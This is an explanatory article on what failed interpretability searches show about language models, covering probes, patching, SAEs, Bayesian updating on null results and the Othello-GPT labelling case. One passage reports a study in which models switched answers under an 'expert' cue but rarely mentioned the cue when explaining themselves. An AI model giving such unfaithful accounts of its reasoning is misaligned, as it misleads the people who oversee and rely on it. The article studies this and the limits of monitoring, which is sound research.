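# What a failure to find an internal feature shows about a neural network

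## What it means to say a model lacks an internal feature

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often look for one particular property, such as whether a language model's internal states differ between true and false sentences. Some of these searches succeed, but many find nothing, which is called a null result. What a null result means depends on how the search worked and which kind of absence the researchers had in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition as one of the field's goals. A monitor that raises no alarm is reassuring only if it would have raised one had dangerous cognition been present.

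### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers. An activation can depend on earlier positions but not later ones, so researchers often examine the last position, the only one whose activation can depend on the whole text.

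Here, a feature is a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the activations represent. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and some researchers use the word only for a single direction in activation space.

A toy case shows what a direction is. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers per position. After a statement about whether a city is in a country, the first number is 1 if the city is in that country and −1 if it is not. The second is −1 if the sentence contains "not" and 1 otherwise.

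| Statement | Activation | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (1, 1) | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | (−1, 1) | no |
| Paris is not in France. | (1, −1) | no |
| Paris is not in Australia. | (−1, −1) | yes |

Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Projecting onto (1, 0) gives the first number, which correctly indicates whether the city and country match in all four rows. The match therefore has a linear representation.

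In this layer, the two activations (h₁, h₂) are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for true statements and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for false ones, so no direction separates the two groups. A linear rule would call a statement true whenever w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b > 0, where w₁, w₂ and b are constants. The true statements require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The false statements require b ≤ 0 by the same reasoning, so no choice of constants works. The two activations still determine whether a statement is true, because their product h₁h₂ is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

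### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. Each training activation has a label, say 1 for true and 0 for false, and training adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels. Researchers then measure its accuracy on examples held out of training. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used the common linear form, in which the probability of "true" is σ(w · (h − μ)). Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation in the training set, w is the learned direction, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For plain statements about cities, they trained on 1,116 examples and tested on 478. A linear probe can detect only linear encodings, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The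 Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Its success shows that one can predict the property from the activations, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. It requires two runs of the model that end in different answers, for example one on a true statement and one on a false statement. The researcher copies the activation at a chosen layer and position from one run into the same place in the other, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and measures how much the answer changes. The result is an effect size for that layer and position. The researcher can also copy activations between two versions of the same model. Ablation is a blunter method that removes part of an activation, or overwrites it with zeros or an average, and needs no second run.

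A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in activations without labels. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each nonzero number. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few nonzero numbers. The list is long because networks are hypothesized to store more features than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The SAE returns a dictionary of latents, each with a direction and an activation value for every input. People or another language model then name a latent by inspecting the inputs on which it is most active. Davies and Khakzar describe one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in many languages.

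### Six claims behind one sentence

"The model has no feature for X" can stand for any of these claims:

- No decoder, however flexible, can recover X from the activations.
- The activations do not encode X in a particular form, such as a direction.
- No latent in a particular SAE's dictionary matches X.
- The model does not compute X on the inputs that the researchers tested.
- The model cannot compute X on any input.
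- The activations encode X, but the model's output does not depend on that encoding.

Activations can fail to encode a property as a direction and still let some decoder recover it. The truth of a statement is a good example, because so many researchers have looked for it. In the toy layer, no direction encodes truth, yet a decoder that multiplies the two numbers recovers it every time. When the input text determines a property, the claim that no decoder could recover it is hard to make true, because a decoder with enough knowledge of its own can work the property out as long as the activations preserve the text. People who say that X "cannot be decoded" nearly always have some limited class of decoders in mind.

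Real models show something close to the toy table. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then applied it to negated ones. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly backwards. From layer 4 on, the probe was almost perfect on plain statements. On negated statements it scored about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but it began to work on them too in the middle layers. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 could correctly report that this probe had found no general truth direction there, but would be wrong to say the same of the whole model.

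Saying that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no latent for a feature is a separate claim from saying that the model's activations lack that information. A dictionary for the toy layer might have one latent for whether the city matches the country and another for "not". These two latents would reconstruct every activation exactly, but neither would represent truth, even though the activations determine it. Sharkey and colleagues write that, more often than not, no small set of latents encodes the concept a user wants.

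A claim that a model lacks a feature on the inputs tested is narrower than it sounds, because the wording around a statement can change what a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For the simplest factual tasks, the probe directions from the two conditions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that sentences placed before a statement often change a probe's output for it, even when they should make no difference. So a failed search on bare statements doesn't rule out finding the feature when the model is prompted to judge them.

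The claim that a model cannot compute X at all is much stronger, and a probe provides little support for it. On equations with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", the probe of Poulis and colleagues scored 0.59 at layer 25 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, which is little better than guessing. But they did not study the model's answers, and a model that fails to check such an equation in one pass might succeed by writing out the intermediate results. A failure in one model also does not show that larger models in the same family would fail. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), reported evidence that linear representations of truth emerge as models get larger, and that larger models have a more abstract version that holds across different topics and sentence structures.

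*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines the last claim on the list, that a property is present and unused. It compares probes with answers in six open models, both as base models and after further training as assistants. The measure, d′, is how well a judge separates two classes. A score of 0 means no separation, a negative score means the judge orders the classes backwards, and 4.54 was the maximum for the study's 748 pairs of negated statements. Probes reached 4.54 in all six base models. The answers of the base Qwen3 8B also reached it, but those of OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and those of Apertus −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus rose to 3.36 and 4.54. Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the statements but misread it.

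The toy table suggests a second reading. Among negated statements, a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe trained only on these could therefore score perfectly on activations that represent the match and the "not" separately, even if the model never combines them. One of Laubrock's tests points to this reading. A probe trained on plain statements ordered the negated ones backwards in both base models (−1.28 and −1.43) and correctly after fine-tuning. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned OLMo 2's activations for the statement itself into the base model at layer 12, the copy carried over 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes the statement. In Apertus, the same exchange carried over at most 23% at any layer, and most of the change was at the positions after the statement. "Encoded but unused" may well be right for Apertus,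 but it is at best partly right for OLMo 2, and a probe score of 4.54 could not have distinguished the two cases.

### Absent from the answers, present inside

A model can give a wrong answer for at least two reasons. Its activations may lack the information the answer needs, or they may contain it without the answer reflecting it. In an appendix to *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, the researchers try to distinguish these cases for one small open model, Qwen3-4B. They ran each item through the model once, saved the activations at every layer, and trained linear probes on them to predict whether the sensor recording contained a fault. They tested the probes on robot episodes not used for training and chose the layer without looking at the test results.

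A probe on Qwen3-4B's activations distinguished faulty runs from healthy ones with 83% accuracy. When asked whether each recording showed an anomaly, the model itself always answered yes and was right 37% of the time, roughly the share of recordings that contained a fault. Its answers alone would suggest that it could not tell the two apart, but its activations carried a usable signal. Always answering "healthy" would have scored about 63%, which is a better baseline for the probe than the 50% of a coin toss, and the probe's accuracy was still clearly higher.

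Two control experiments show that the gap is poor evidence that Qwen3-4B had learned a feature for faults. The same kind of probe scored 83% on simple statistics of the raw sensor channels, without a language model, and 84% on the activations of a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. The fault signal was already in the input, and almost any processing would have preserved it about as well. The appendix fairly calls the result a read-out failure, because the activations contained information that a linear rule could have used and the model's answers did not reflect it.

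Probes for the type of fault, which had six options, averaged 45% accuracy over three random seeds on the trained model and also 45% on the untrained network. The model's own answers were right 13% of the time, below the 17% expected from blind guessing. The appendix concludes only that the model has no linear representation of the fault type beyond what random weights provide, and states that this is different from the information being absent.

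### Why finding and not finding are unequal

Finding a feature at one layer and position, with one set of inputs and one way of reading the activations, is enough to show that a model has it, provided that the result survives checks like the one against an untrained network in *FactoryBench*. Failures elsewhere do not undo that result. At layer 7 of Llama, the plain-statement probe classifies negated sentences backwards, but the probe that classifies them correctly in the middle layers still shows that the model has the feature.

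To show that a feature is absent, researchers would have to rule out every possible encoding in every activation, since finding the feature once would disprove the claim. A ten-token statement produces 320 activations in Llama's 32 layers, one for each token at each layer. Poulis and colleagues searched more layers than most earlier work on truth directions, but they read only the last token position, which gives 32 of those 320 activations. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a nonlinear encoding or one distributed across the network. Each new prompt also produces more activations to check, and there is no complete list of possible encodings to test.

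An experiment can directly establish only a narrow result, for instance that a linear probe at the last position failed to separate true from false statements on a given set of prompts. Treating this as evidence that the model lacks the feature requires an estimate of how often the same search would fail if the feature were present.

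## How much a failed search should change one's belief

How much a failed search for a feature in a neural network should change one's belief in the feature depends on how often the search would have succeeded if the feature had been there. A common reply to arguments from failed searches is that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, using this slogan in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. For a neural network, the slogan would mean that a failed search should leave one's belief in the feature unchanged, which is correct for some searches and badly wrong for others.

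### When the slogan fails

Stephens, a philosopher, tests the slogan with probability theory. In one of his examples, a cabin owner looks outside and sees no bear tracks in the snow. The owner has some reason to think that no bear has visited, because tracks are more likely after a visit than without one, even if a visit doesn't always leave them. But if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely with or without a visit, so it isn't evidence for either. Someone who never looks outside has no evidence either, since they would see no tracks whether or not a bear had visited.

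Stephens concludes that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever someone has really searched and the evidence was more likely to turn up if the hypothesis was true. He acknowledges that this gives only the direction in which belief should change. The size of the change depends on two error rates.

### The rule for a null result

The sensitivity, s, is the probability that a search finds the feature when it is present. The false positive rate, f, is the probability that the search reports the feature when it is absent. A null result therefore has probability 1 − s if the feature is present and 1 − f if it is absent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

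posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

The odds are the probability that the feature is present divided by the probability that it is absent. They are called the prior odds before the search and the posterior odds after it.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some feature, which means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The researcher runs a search that has a 90% chance of finding the feature if it exists (s) and a 5% chance of reporting it if it doesn't (f). If the search finds nothing, the researcher multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), or 0.10/0.95, which lowers them to about 0.045, a probability of about 4%.

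In 1,000 such cases, the feature would be present in 300 and absent in 700. With f = 5%, the search would correctly find nothing in 665 of the 700. The number it would miss among the other 300 depends on its sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Present but missed | Absent and not reported | Chance of presence after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 665 | 4% |
| 60% | 120 | 665 | 15% |
| 30% | 210 | 665 | 24% |
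| 5% | 285 | 665 | 30% |

In the bottom row, s equals f, so the search is equally likely to report the feature whether it is present or absent. A failed search is then no evidence that the feature is absent, and the slogan holds exactly, as in the example of the cabin with the friend who covers the tracks.

The 30% row helps explain why the slogan sounds right so often. A search with that sensitivity would report the feature in 90 of the 300 cases where it is present and in 35 of the 700 where it is absent, so a success would raise the chance of presence from 30% to 72%. A failure must therefore lower that chance, but only a little, because seven out of eight of these searches fail.

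The false positive rate matters much less for a null result. In the top row, increasing f from 5% to 20% would raise the chance that the feature is present only from 4% to 5%. After a positive result, the same change would lower that chance from 89% to 66%.

### Trials too small to find anything

In their well-known note *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. By convention, a difference is significant if equally good treatments would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This sets f at 5%, but s depends on the size of the trial.

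Their main example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although they reported calculating that they needed 1,800. If the difference they were looking for was real, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. Its s was therefore about equal to its f, and the lack of significance was no evidence about whether that difference existed. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

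The trial's 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with its results, extended to 20 percentage points in the cure rate. The trial therefore gave some evidence against larger differences, and reporting the result only as "not significant" omits this evidence. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) identifies the same mistake in a trial of adenoid removal. The researchers called the operation ineffective against further ear infections, although their confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

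A larger set of trials tested drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, in patients who had had a heart attack. The pooled results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but only five of the 24 trials had found a significant effect. If 5/24, or about 21%, roughly estimates the sensitivity of one trial, then a single null result should have lowered a 30% belief in the drugs only to about 26%. Altman and Bland write that the lack of significance in most of the trials long delayed recognition of streptokinase's value. Even counting the significant results would have helped, because useless drugs would have produced only about one in 24 trials.

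Like a small trial, a probing study with few examples or noisy labels can miss something that is there, so its null result may reflect the dataset more than the model.

### Why several failed methods may add little

A researcher who doubts one method can try others. Suppose three methods each miss a present feature 40% of the time and have a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a present feature 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and all three will correctly find nothing in about 86% of the cases where the feature is absent. Three null results would then lower a 30% belief that the feature is present to about 3%.

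Independence means that a miss by one method does not make a miss by another more likely. This condition is hard to meet when the methods share assumptions. If all three examine only the last token position, they will all miss a feature that the model encodes elsewhere. They will also all miss a feature if the researcher runs them on prompts that never lead the model to compute it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a present feature has an encoding that none of the three methods can read. Each method still misses 40% of present features overall, so it must miss one in seven of those with readable encodings, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4. If the methods are independent in every other way, the chance that all three miss a present feature is

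0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ ≈ 0.302

or about 30%, nearly five times as high as under full independence. The first null result lowers the researcher's belief from 30% to 15%, and the next two lower it only to 13%. Adding more methods with the same blind spot would not help much. Even an unlimited number of them, with no false positives at all, could not bring the figure below about 11%.

The failure of a method with different weaknesses would be stronger evidence that the feature is absent. If a fourth method found 60% of present features regardless of their encoding, its failure would lower the researcher's belief that the feature is present from 13% to 6%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends less on the number of failed methods than on the probability that all of them would fail if the feature were present, which depends mostly on what the methods have in common.

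### Sensitivity to a stated encoding

How often a probe finds a feature depends on how and where the model encodes it, and on which inputs, so a figure such as 90% is meaningless without those details. A linear probe at layer 20 might find nearly every feature that layer 20 encodes as a direction, but almost none that the model encodes nonlinearly or in other layers.

Suppose the researcher's 30% belief that the model represents X consists of a 5% chance that layer 20 encodes X as a direction and a 25% chance that the model encodes it in some other way. If the layer-20 direction exists, the probe detects it 90% of the time. If the model encodes X in another way, the probe gives a positive result only 5% of the time, the same rate as when X is absent. A null result then nearly rules out a direction at layer 20, lowering its probability from 5% to about 0.6%, but it lowers the probability that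 the model represents X at all only from 30% to about 27%.

Another researcher might also start at 30% but assign 25 of those percentage points to the model representing X as a direction at layer 20, and five to all other ways it could represent X. For this person, the same null result lowers the chance that the model represents X to about 10%. Both researchers have applied the rule correctly, but they disagree about how models usually encode features, and therefore about how likely the probe is to find X if the model represents it.

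Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the argument that linear encodings are the natural format for networks because networks consist mostly of linear functions. But even a linear encoding may be missing from the layer a researcher checks, as the early-layer failures of Poulis and colleagues' truth probe suggest. The best evidence about a search's sensitivity would come from running the same search on features that researchers already know are present.

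In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer uses paleogeology to criticise the view that absence of evidence counts only when one would strongly expect to find evidence. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, but they argue from absence anyway. According to Brewer, they do this because it helps them investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions that connect a hypothesis to the evidence.

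The formula does not require strong expectations, since a search with a sensitivity of 30% still provides a little evidence when it fails. But Brewer's account describes a sensible use of a failed probe. In the example, the auxiliary hypothesis is that a model that represents X would do so as a direction at layer 20. Someone confident that the model represents X should respond to the null result mainly by doubting that hypothesis and looking elsewhere.

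### "Strong evidence" or "not established"

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when every method fails. Yetman, a philosopher, argues that language models rely at least partly on internal representations and not only on memorised look-up tables. He considers a single probe's failure poor evidence that information is absent, just as a child getting stuck on the clues in a scavenger hunt does not show that an adult would get stuck too. He therefore recommends trying many different probes. If all of them fail, he takes this as "strong (though defeasible)" evidence that the information is absent, and infers that the network is probably using something like a look-up table.

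According to the formula, several failed probes can be strong evidence of absence even when one is poor evidence, if the probes fail for different reasons. With the numbers from the three-method example, one failure divides the odds of presence by about 2.4, and three independent failures divide them by about 13. With the shared blind spot, three failures divide them by less than 3. If strong evidence must divide the odds by at least ten, the chance that a present feature has an encoding none of the probes can read must be less than about 9%. Varying the size and type of probe reduces that chance, but probes trained on the same activations and labelled inputs still share many ways to fail.

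Yetman also infers from failed probes that a network uses a look-up table, and this inference depends on the prior too. The prior against a look-up table can be high, as one of his own examples shows. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on the move sequences of millions of games of Othello, without telling it the rules. When they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, 99.98% of the moves it made in a standard test were legal. A plain look-up table could not have done this, because it would have had no entries for the missing games.

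Yetman warns that behaviour alone never proves that a system has a representation, since a driver can reach an unfamiliar school with a map or by taking every right turn. Even so, when a network like this does well on genuinely new cases, someone might reasonably start out 90% confident that it represents the board, and a failed probe is then partly evidence that the probe is inadequate. If a search with s = 90% and f = 5% found nothing, that confidence should fall only to about 49%. Three failures with the shared blind spot would lower it from 90% to about 76%.

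Eftekharizadeh (2026) takes a more cautious position in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how language models explain their own answers. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which a "domain expert" endorsed a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, at most 6.4% of their explanations mentioned the cue. He then looked for signs that the computation behind the explanation was still sensitive to the cue.

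The search was for the use of information, not its presence, since a linear method could recover which option the cue named almost perfectly from the activations. Eftekharizadeh tried three approaches:

- He looked for a small set of components that carried the cue's effect on the explanation.
- He copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation.
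- He edited the direction that encoded the cue.

None of them produced an effect that survived the controls in any of the three models. He argues that such a result supports only the verdict "not established", because the model could use the cue through a nonlinear encoding or through components that were not tested.

This caution is justified for the broad question of whether the explanation uses the cue at all. As Eftekharizadeh points out, none of the three approaches could detect a pathway that required coordinated changes at several token positions. The search for components, much like the octreotide trial, also had too little statistical resolution. Its effect was 0.57 times the spread of the measurements, and its own test required a ratio of 2.

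A fourth model, which he tested later, did meet his criterion on one measure. This is only weak evidence that the model uses the cue direction, because the edits along that direction were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits.

Narrower questions allow a stronger conclusion than "not established." In Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three main models, Eftekharizadeh erased the cue direction at one layer and position and measured how much the model's prediction for the start of the explanation changed. On a scale where changing the cue itself counts as 100%, the effect was 0.00%, with an interval from −0.29% to 0.30%. The test would almost certainly have detected an effect of even 1%, so erasing this direction at that layer and position had practically no effect on that prediction.

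The copying experiment supports a similar but looser conclusion. Copied activations moved the explanation readout by 0.194 when they came from a run with the original cue and by 0.189 when they came from a run with a different one, so nearly all of the effect was unrelated to which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh estimates that the data are still consistent with a cue-specific effect about 2% as large as the natural one. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect through the copied components but almost no evidence against a very small one. Equivalence tests are a formal way to rule out effects above a chosen size.

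Eftekharizadeh estimated by simulation that his main test had a statistical power of 97%, 94% and 86% for the three models. These sensitivities are high, but they apply only to an effect that the test was built to measure. For a pathway that his edits never touched, s could be as low as f, however many questions he used.

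## Probes that test the wrong form of a feature

A probe can miss a feature, however much data it has, if it tests for a form of the feature that the network does not use. The best-known example comes from Othello-GPT, the network that kept making legal moves even though a quarter of the game tree was missing from its training data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports that linear probes failed to find the state of the board in the network's activations. The researchers reasonably inferred that any representation of the board was not a simple linear one. In 2023, other researchers found a linear representation by changing the probe's labels.

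### Two ways to label a board

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 tiles with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so a list of moves does not directly show a disc's colour later in the game.

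Othello-GPT, a small language model with eight layers and 512 numbers in each activation, receives only such lists as input. Its vocabulary is the 60 tiles that are empty at the start of a game. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. The best linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Two-layer probes, which can compute nonlinear functions of an activation, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. A powerful enough probe could compute the board from the moves by itself, but the two-layer probes still had an error rate of about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information by adjusting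 activations until a probe's output for one tile changed to a different colour. The model's predictions changed to match the edited board.

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the model had a simpler representation. While studying individual neurons, he noticed that some were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. These two patterns are the same if each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda trained separate linear probes for colour on odd and even moves, and they were nearly perfect. Each also worked reasonably well on the other moves once he flipped its output.

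*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared the two sets of labels on the network that Li and colleagues trained.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

More data would not have made linear probes work with the colour labels, since the training set already held 3.5 million games. Nanda and colleagues also used the new directions to change the model's predictions. When they flipped a disc by adding one direction to the activations, the predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors for the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The more complicated edits with the two-layer probes had averaged 0.12 errors.

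Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found almost the same contrast, 75.8% versus 99.5%. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the linear representation of the board as established and the nonlinear one as an early suggestion.

Nanda reports that before the result was known, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the two-layer probes were computing colour from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors and later one of Nanda's, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

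In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for evidence that didn't depend on probes because, they argue, probes can exploit spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello games and fitted linear maps between the final-layer activations of different models. The activations matched closely, in some cases even when the maps were fitted without information about which activations came from the same position. They consider this stronger evidence that the models learn the board.

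The method needs no labels for the tiles, so a poor choice of labels cannot make it fail. But it is less specific. Two models might match because both track which moves are legal, and a close match does not show how either model encodes the discs.

### How two readable properties can hide a third

To see why the colour labels failed, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product of m and t.

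| About to move | Disc belongs to | t | m | Colour c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player about to move | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | opponent | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | player about to move | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

This relation is an exclusive-or because the disc is white when exactly one of m and t is −1. The truth of the city statements in the toy layer had the same structure, so here too a linear probe can read m and t perfectly but not c.

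Researchers usually train linear probes by logistic regression, which does especially badly here. It predicts black with probability σ(w₁m + w₂t + b) and adjusts the constants to minimise the average of

log(1 + e^(−c(w₁m + w₂t + b)))

over the training examples. When all three constants are zero, the slope of this loss is −½ times the average of cm for w₁, of ct for w₂, and of c for b. But cm = t and ct = m, because m² and t² are always 1. Over the four cases, t, m and c all average zero, so every slope is zero. The loss is bowl-shaped, which means that a point with zero slope is its minimum. Training therefore ends with zero weights and gives every disc a 50% chance of being black.

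Some linear rules do better than this. "Black if m + t > 1" gets every case right except the last, and no line can get more than three of the four right. Logistic regression does not learn such a rule, because the one confident mistake would raise the loss by more than the three correct answers would lower it.

A two-layer probe needs only two hidden units to tell black discs from white ones. One outputs m + t when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −(m + t). Their outputs add up to 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones. Nanda speculates that the two-layer probes of Li and colleagues learned to do something like this.

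If so, the model may never compute which discs are black and which are white. As Hazineh and colleagues point out, it doesn't need to, because the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. The linear probes for colour would then have failed because the activations had no direction for colour. It was a mistake to infer from this failure that the activations had no linear representation of the board.

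### Where the 75% came from

Arithmetic suggests that an accuracy of 75% with three possible answers reflected a nearly perfect representation of one part of the board and almost none of the other, rather than a weak representation of the whole board.

An Othello board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so over the positions after moves 1 to 59 it holds an average of 34 discs and 30 empty tiles. A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the disc colours at random would get an average of 47 of the 64 tiles right (the 30 empty tiles and half of the 34 discs), or 73.4%. In the study by Li and colleagues, the linear probes on the untrained network got 73.3%.

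The match makes sense, because a tile that has received a disc never becomes empty again. Whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, and even random weights preserve much of that list. A probe that correctly separated occupied tiles from empty ones would need to get only 53% of the colours right to reach the 75.0% accuracy reported by Nanda and colleagues, and only 62% to match the 79.6% of Li and colleagues' best linear probe.

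Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, defines the floor as the score that can be reached from simple inputs alone. A probe score at or below the floor does not establish that the activations contain anything more than those inputs. Othello is one of four published cases that Garg re-examines against a floor. For the colour probes, the natural floor is the score one can reach from the list of occupied tiles, which is far higher than the 33% from guessing blindly among three answers. An untrained network can give a poor estimate of this floor. Nanda and colleagues report at most 37% for theirs, which is less than the 47% one would score by calling every tile empty.

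Measuring how well the probe told the colours apart on occupied tiles would have made the failure much clearer. An accuracy of 53% on a two-way choice is near chance, which suggests that either the information is missing or the probe cannot read the form it takes. The overall accuracy of 75% suggests instead that the probe found the right information but read it imprecisely.

### Choosing what to look for

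Someone watching a game would naturally label the pieces black and white. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and they doubt that we can always tell which description of a feature is the natural one. Suppose a network calculates gravity and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

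When a network stores a feature in a different form from the one a linear probe tests for, the probe may still work well or may fail completely. Suppose a network stores the square of a distance, and the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A linear probe for the distance would explain 94% of its variance. Now suppose a neuron stores an object's position to the left or right of a centre line as a number between −1 and 1, again spread evenly. A linear probe on that neuron for the object's distance from the line would explain none of the variance, although the distance is just the stored number without its sign.

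Nanda's probes for odd and even moves suggest a general test for a hidden exclusive-or. The researcher splits the data by a second property, trains a probe for the first property on one half, and tests it on the other. If the probe is accurate on the half it was trained on but gets the other half backwards, the activations probably encode the exclusive-or of the two properties. The truth probe that ranked negated sentences backwards in Llama's early layers showed the same pattern, with negation as the second property.

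It is hard to know which second property to try. With 1,000 candidate properties there are 499,500 pairs, and testing them all at a 5% false positive rate would produce about 25,000 positives even if no pair were real. Nanda avoided this search because the behaviour of individual neurons had suggested using whose turn it was as the second property.

A probe trained on the right labels can still miss part of a representation. The squares of an Othello board and the owners of the discs are distinct concepts, but using a separate probe for each square treats every combination of square and owner as unrelated to the others. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses tensor product representation probes to look for structure shared by the directions that separate probes find.

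### Features spread over many neurons

Before training a probe, a researcher might check whether any single neuron responds to the feature. This check can miss a feature that the network represents as a direction involving many neurons.

Suppose 100 neurons each have an average value 0.2 standard deviations higher for true statements than for false ones. Suppose also that the random variation is normally distributed and independent between neurons, and that true and false statements are equally common. The best cut-off for one neuron is halfway between the two averages, 0.1 standard deviations from each. It classifies a statement correctly with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

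Adding up all 100 neurons gives a much better result. The average sum differs between the two classes by 100 × 0.2 = 20, while the standard deviation within each class is √100 = 10. The classes are therefore two standard deviations apart, so a cut-off halfway between them is correct with probability Φ(1), or 84%. No other weighting does better, because the neurons are all equally informative.

A search through single neurons would probably miss this feature. With 200 test statements, each neuron has only about a 20% chance of differing significantly from guessing. But about 20 of the 100 neurons would differ significantly, compared with about five if none carried any information. As with the trials of clot-dissolving drugs, the number of significant results is informative even though most individual results are not significant.

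The gain from adding neurons depends on how independent they are. If their random variation had a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the standard deviation of the sum would rise from 10 to 33, and the best possible accuracy would fall from 84% to 62%. A probe must also learn its weights from data. With independent neurons but only 25 examples of each class, a probe that used the differences between the class averages as its weights would reach only about 72%.

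*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that inspecting single neurons would miss most of what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a large model. The researchers trained an SAE with about a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, and compared a random subset of the latents with every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, a level at which a neuron would account for only 9% of the variance in the latent's activity. They also examined a sample of the best matches by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning between latent and neuron.

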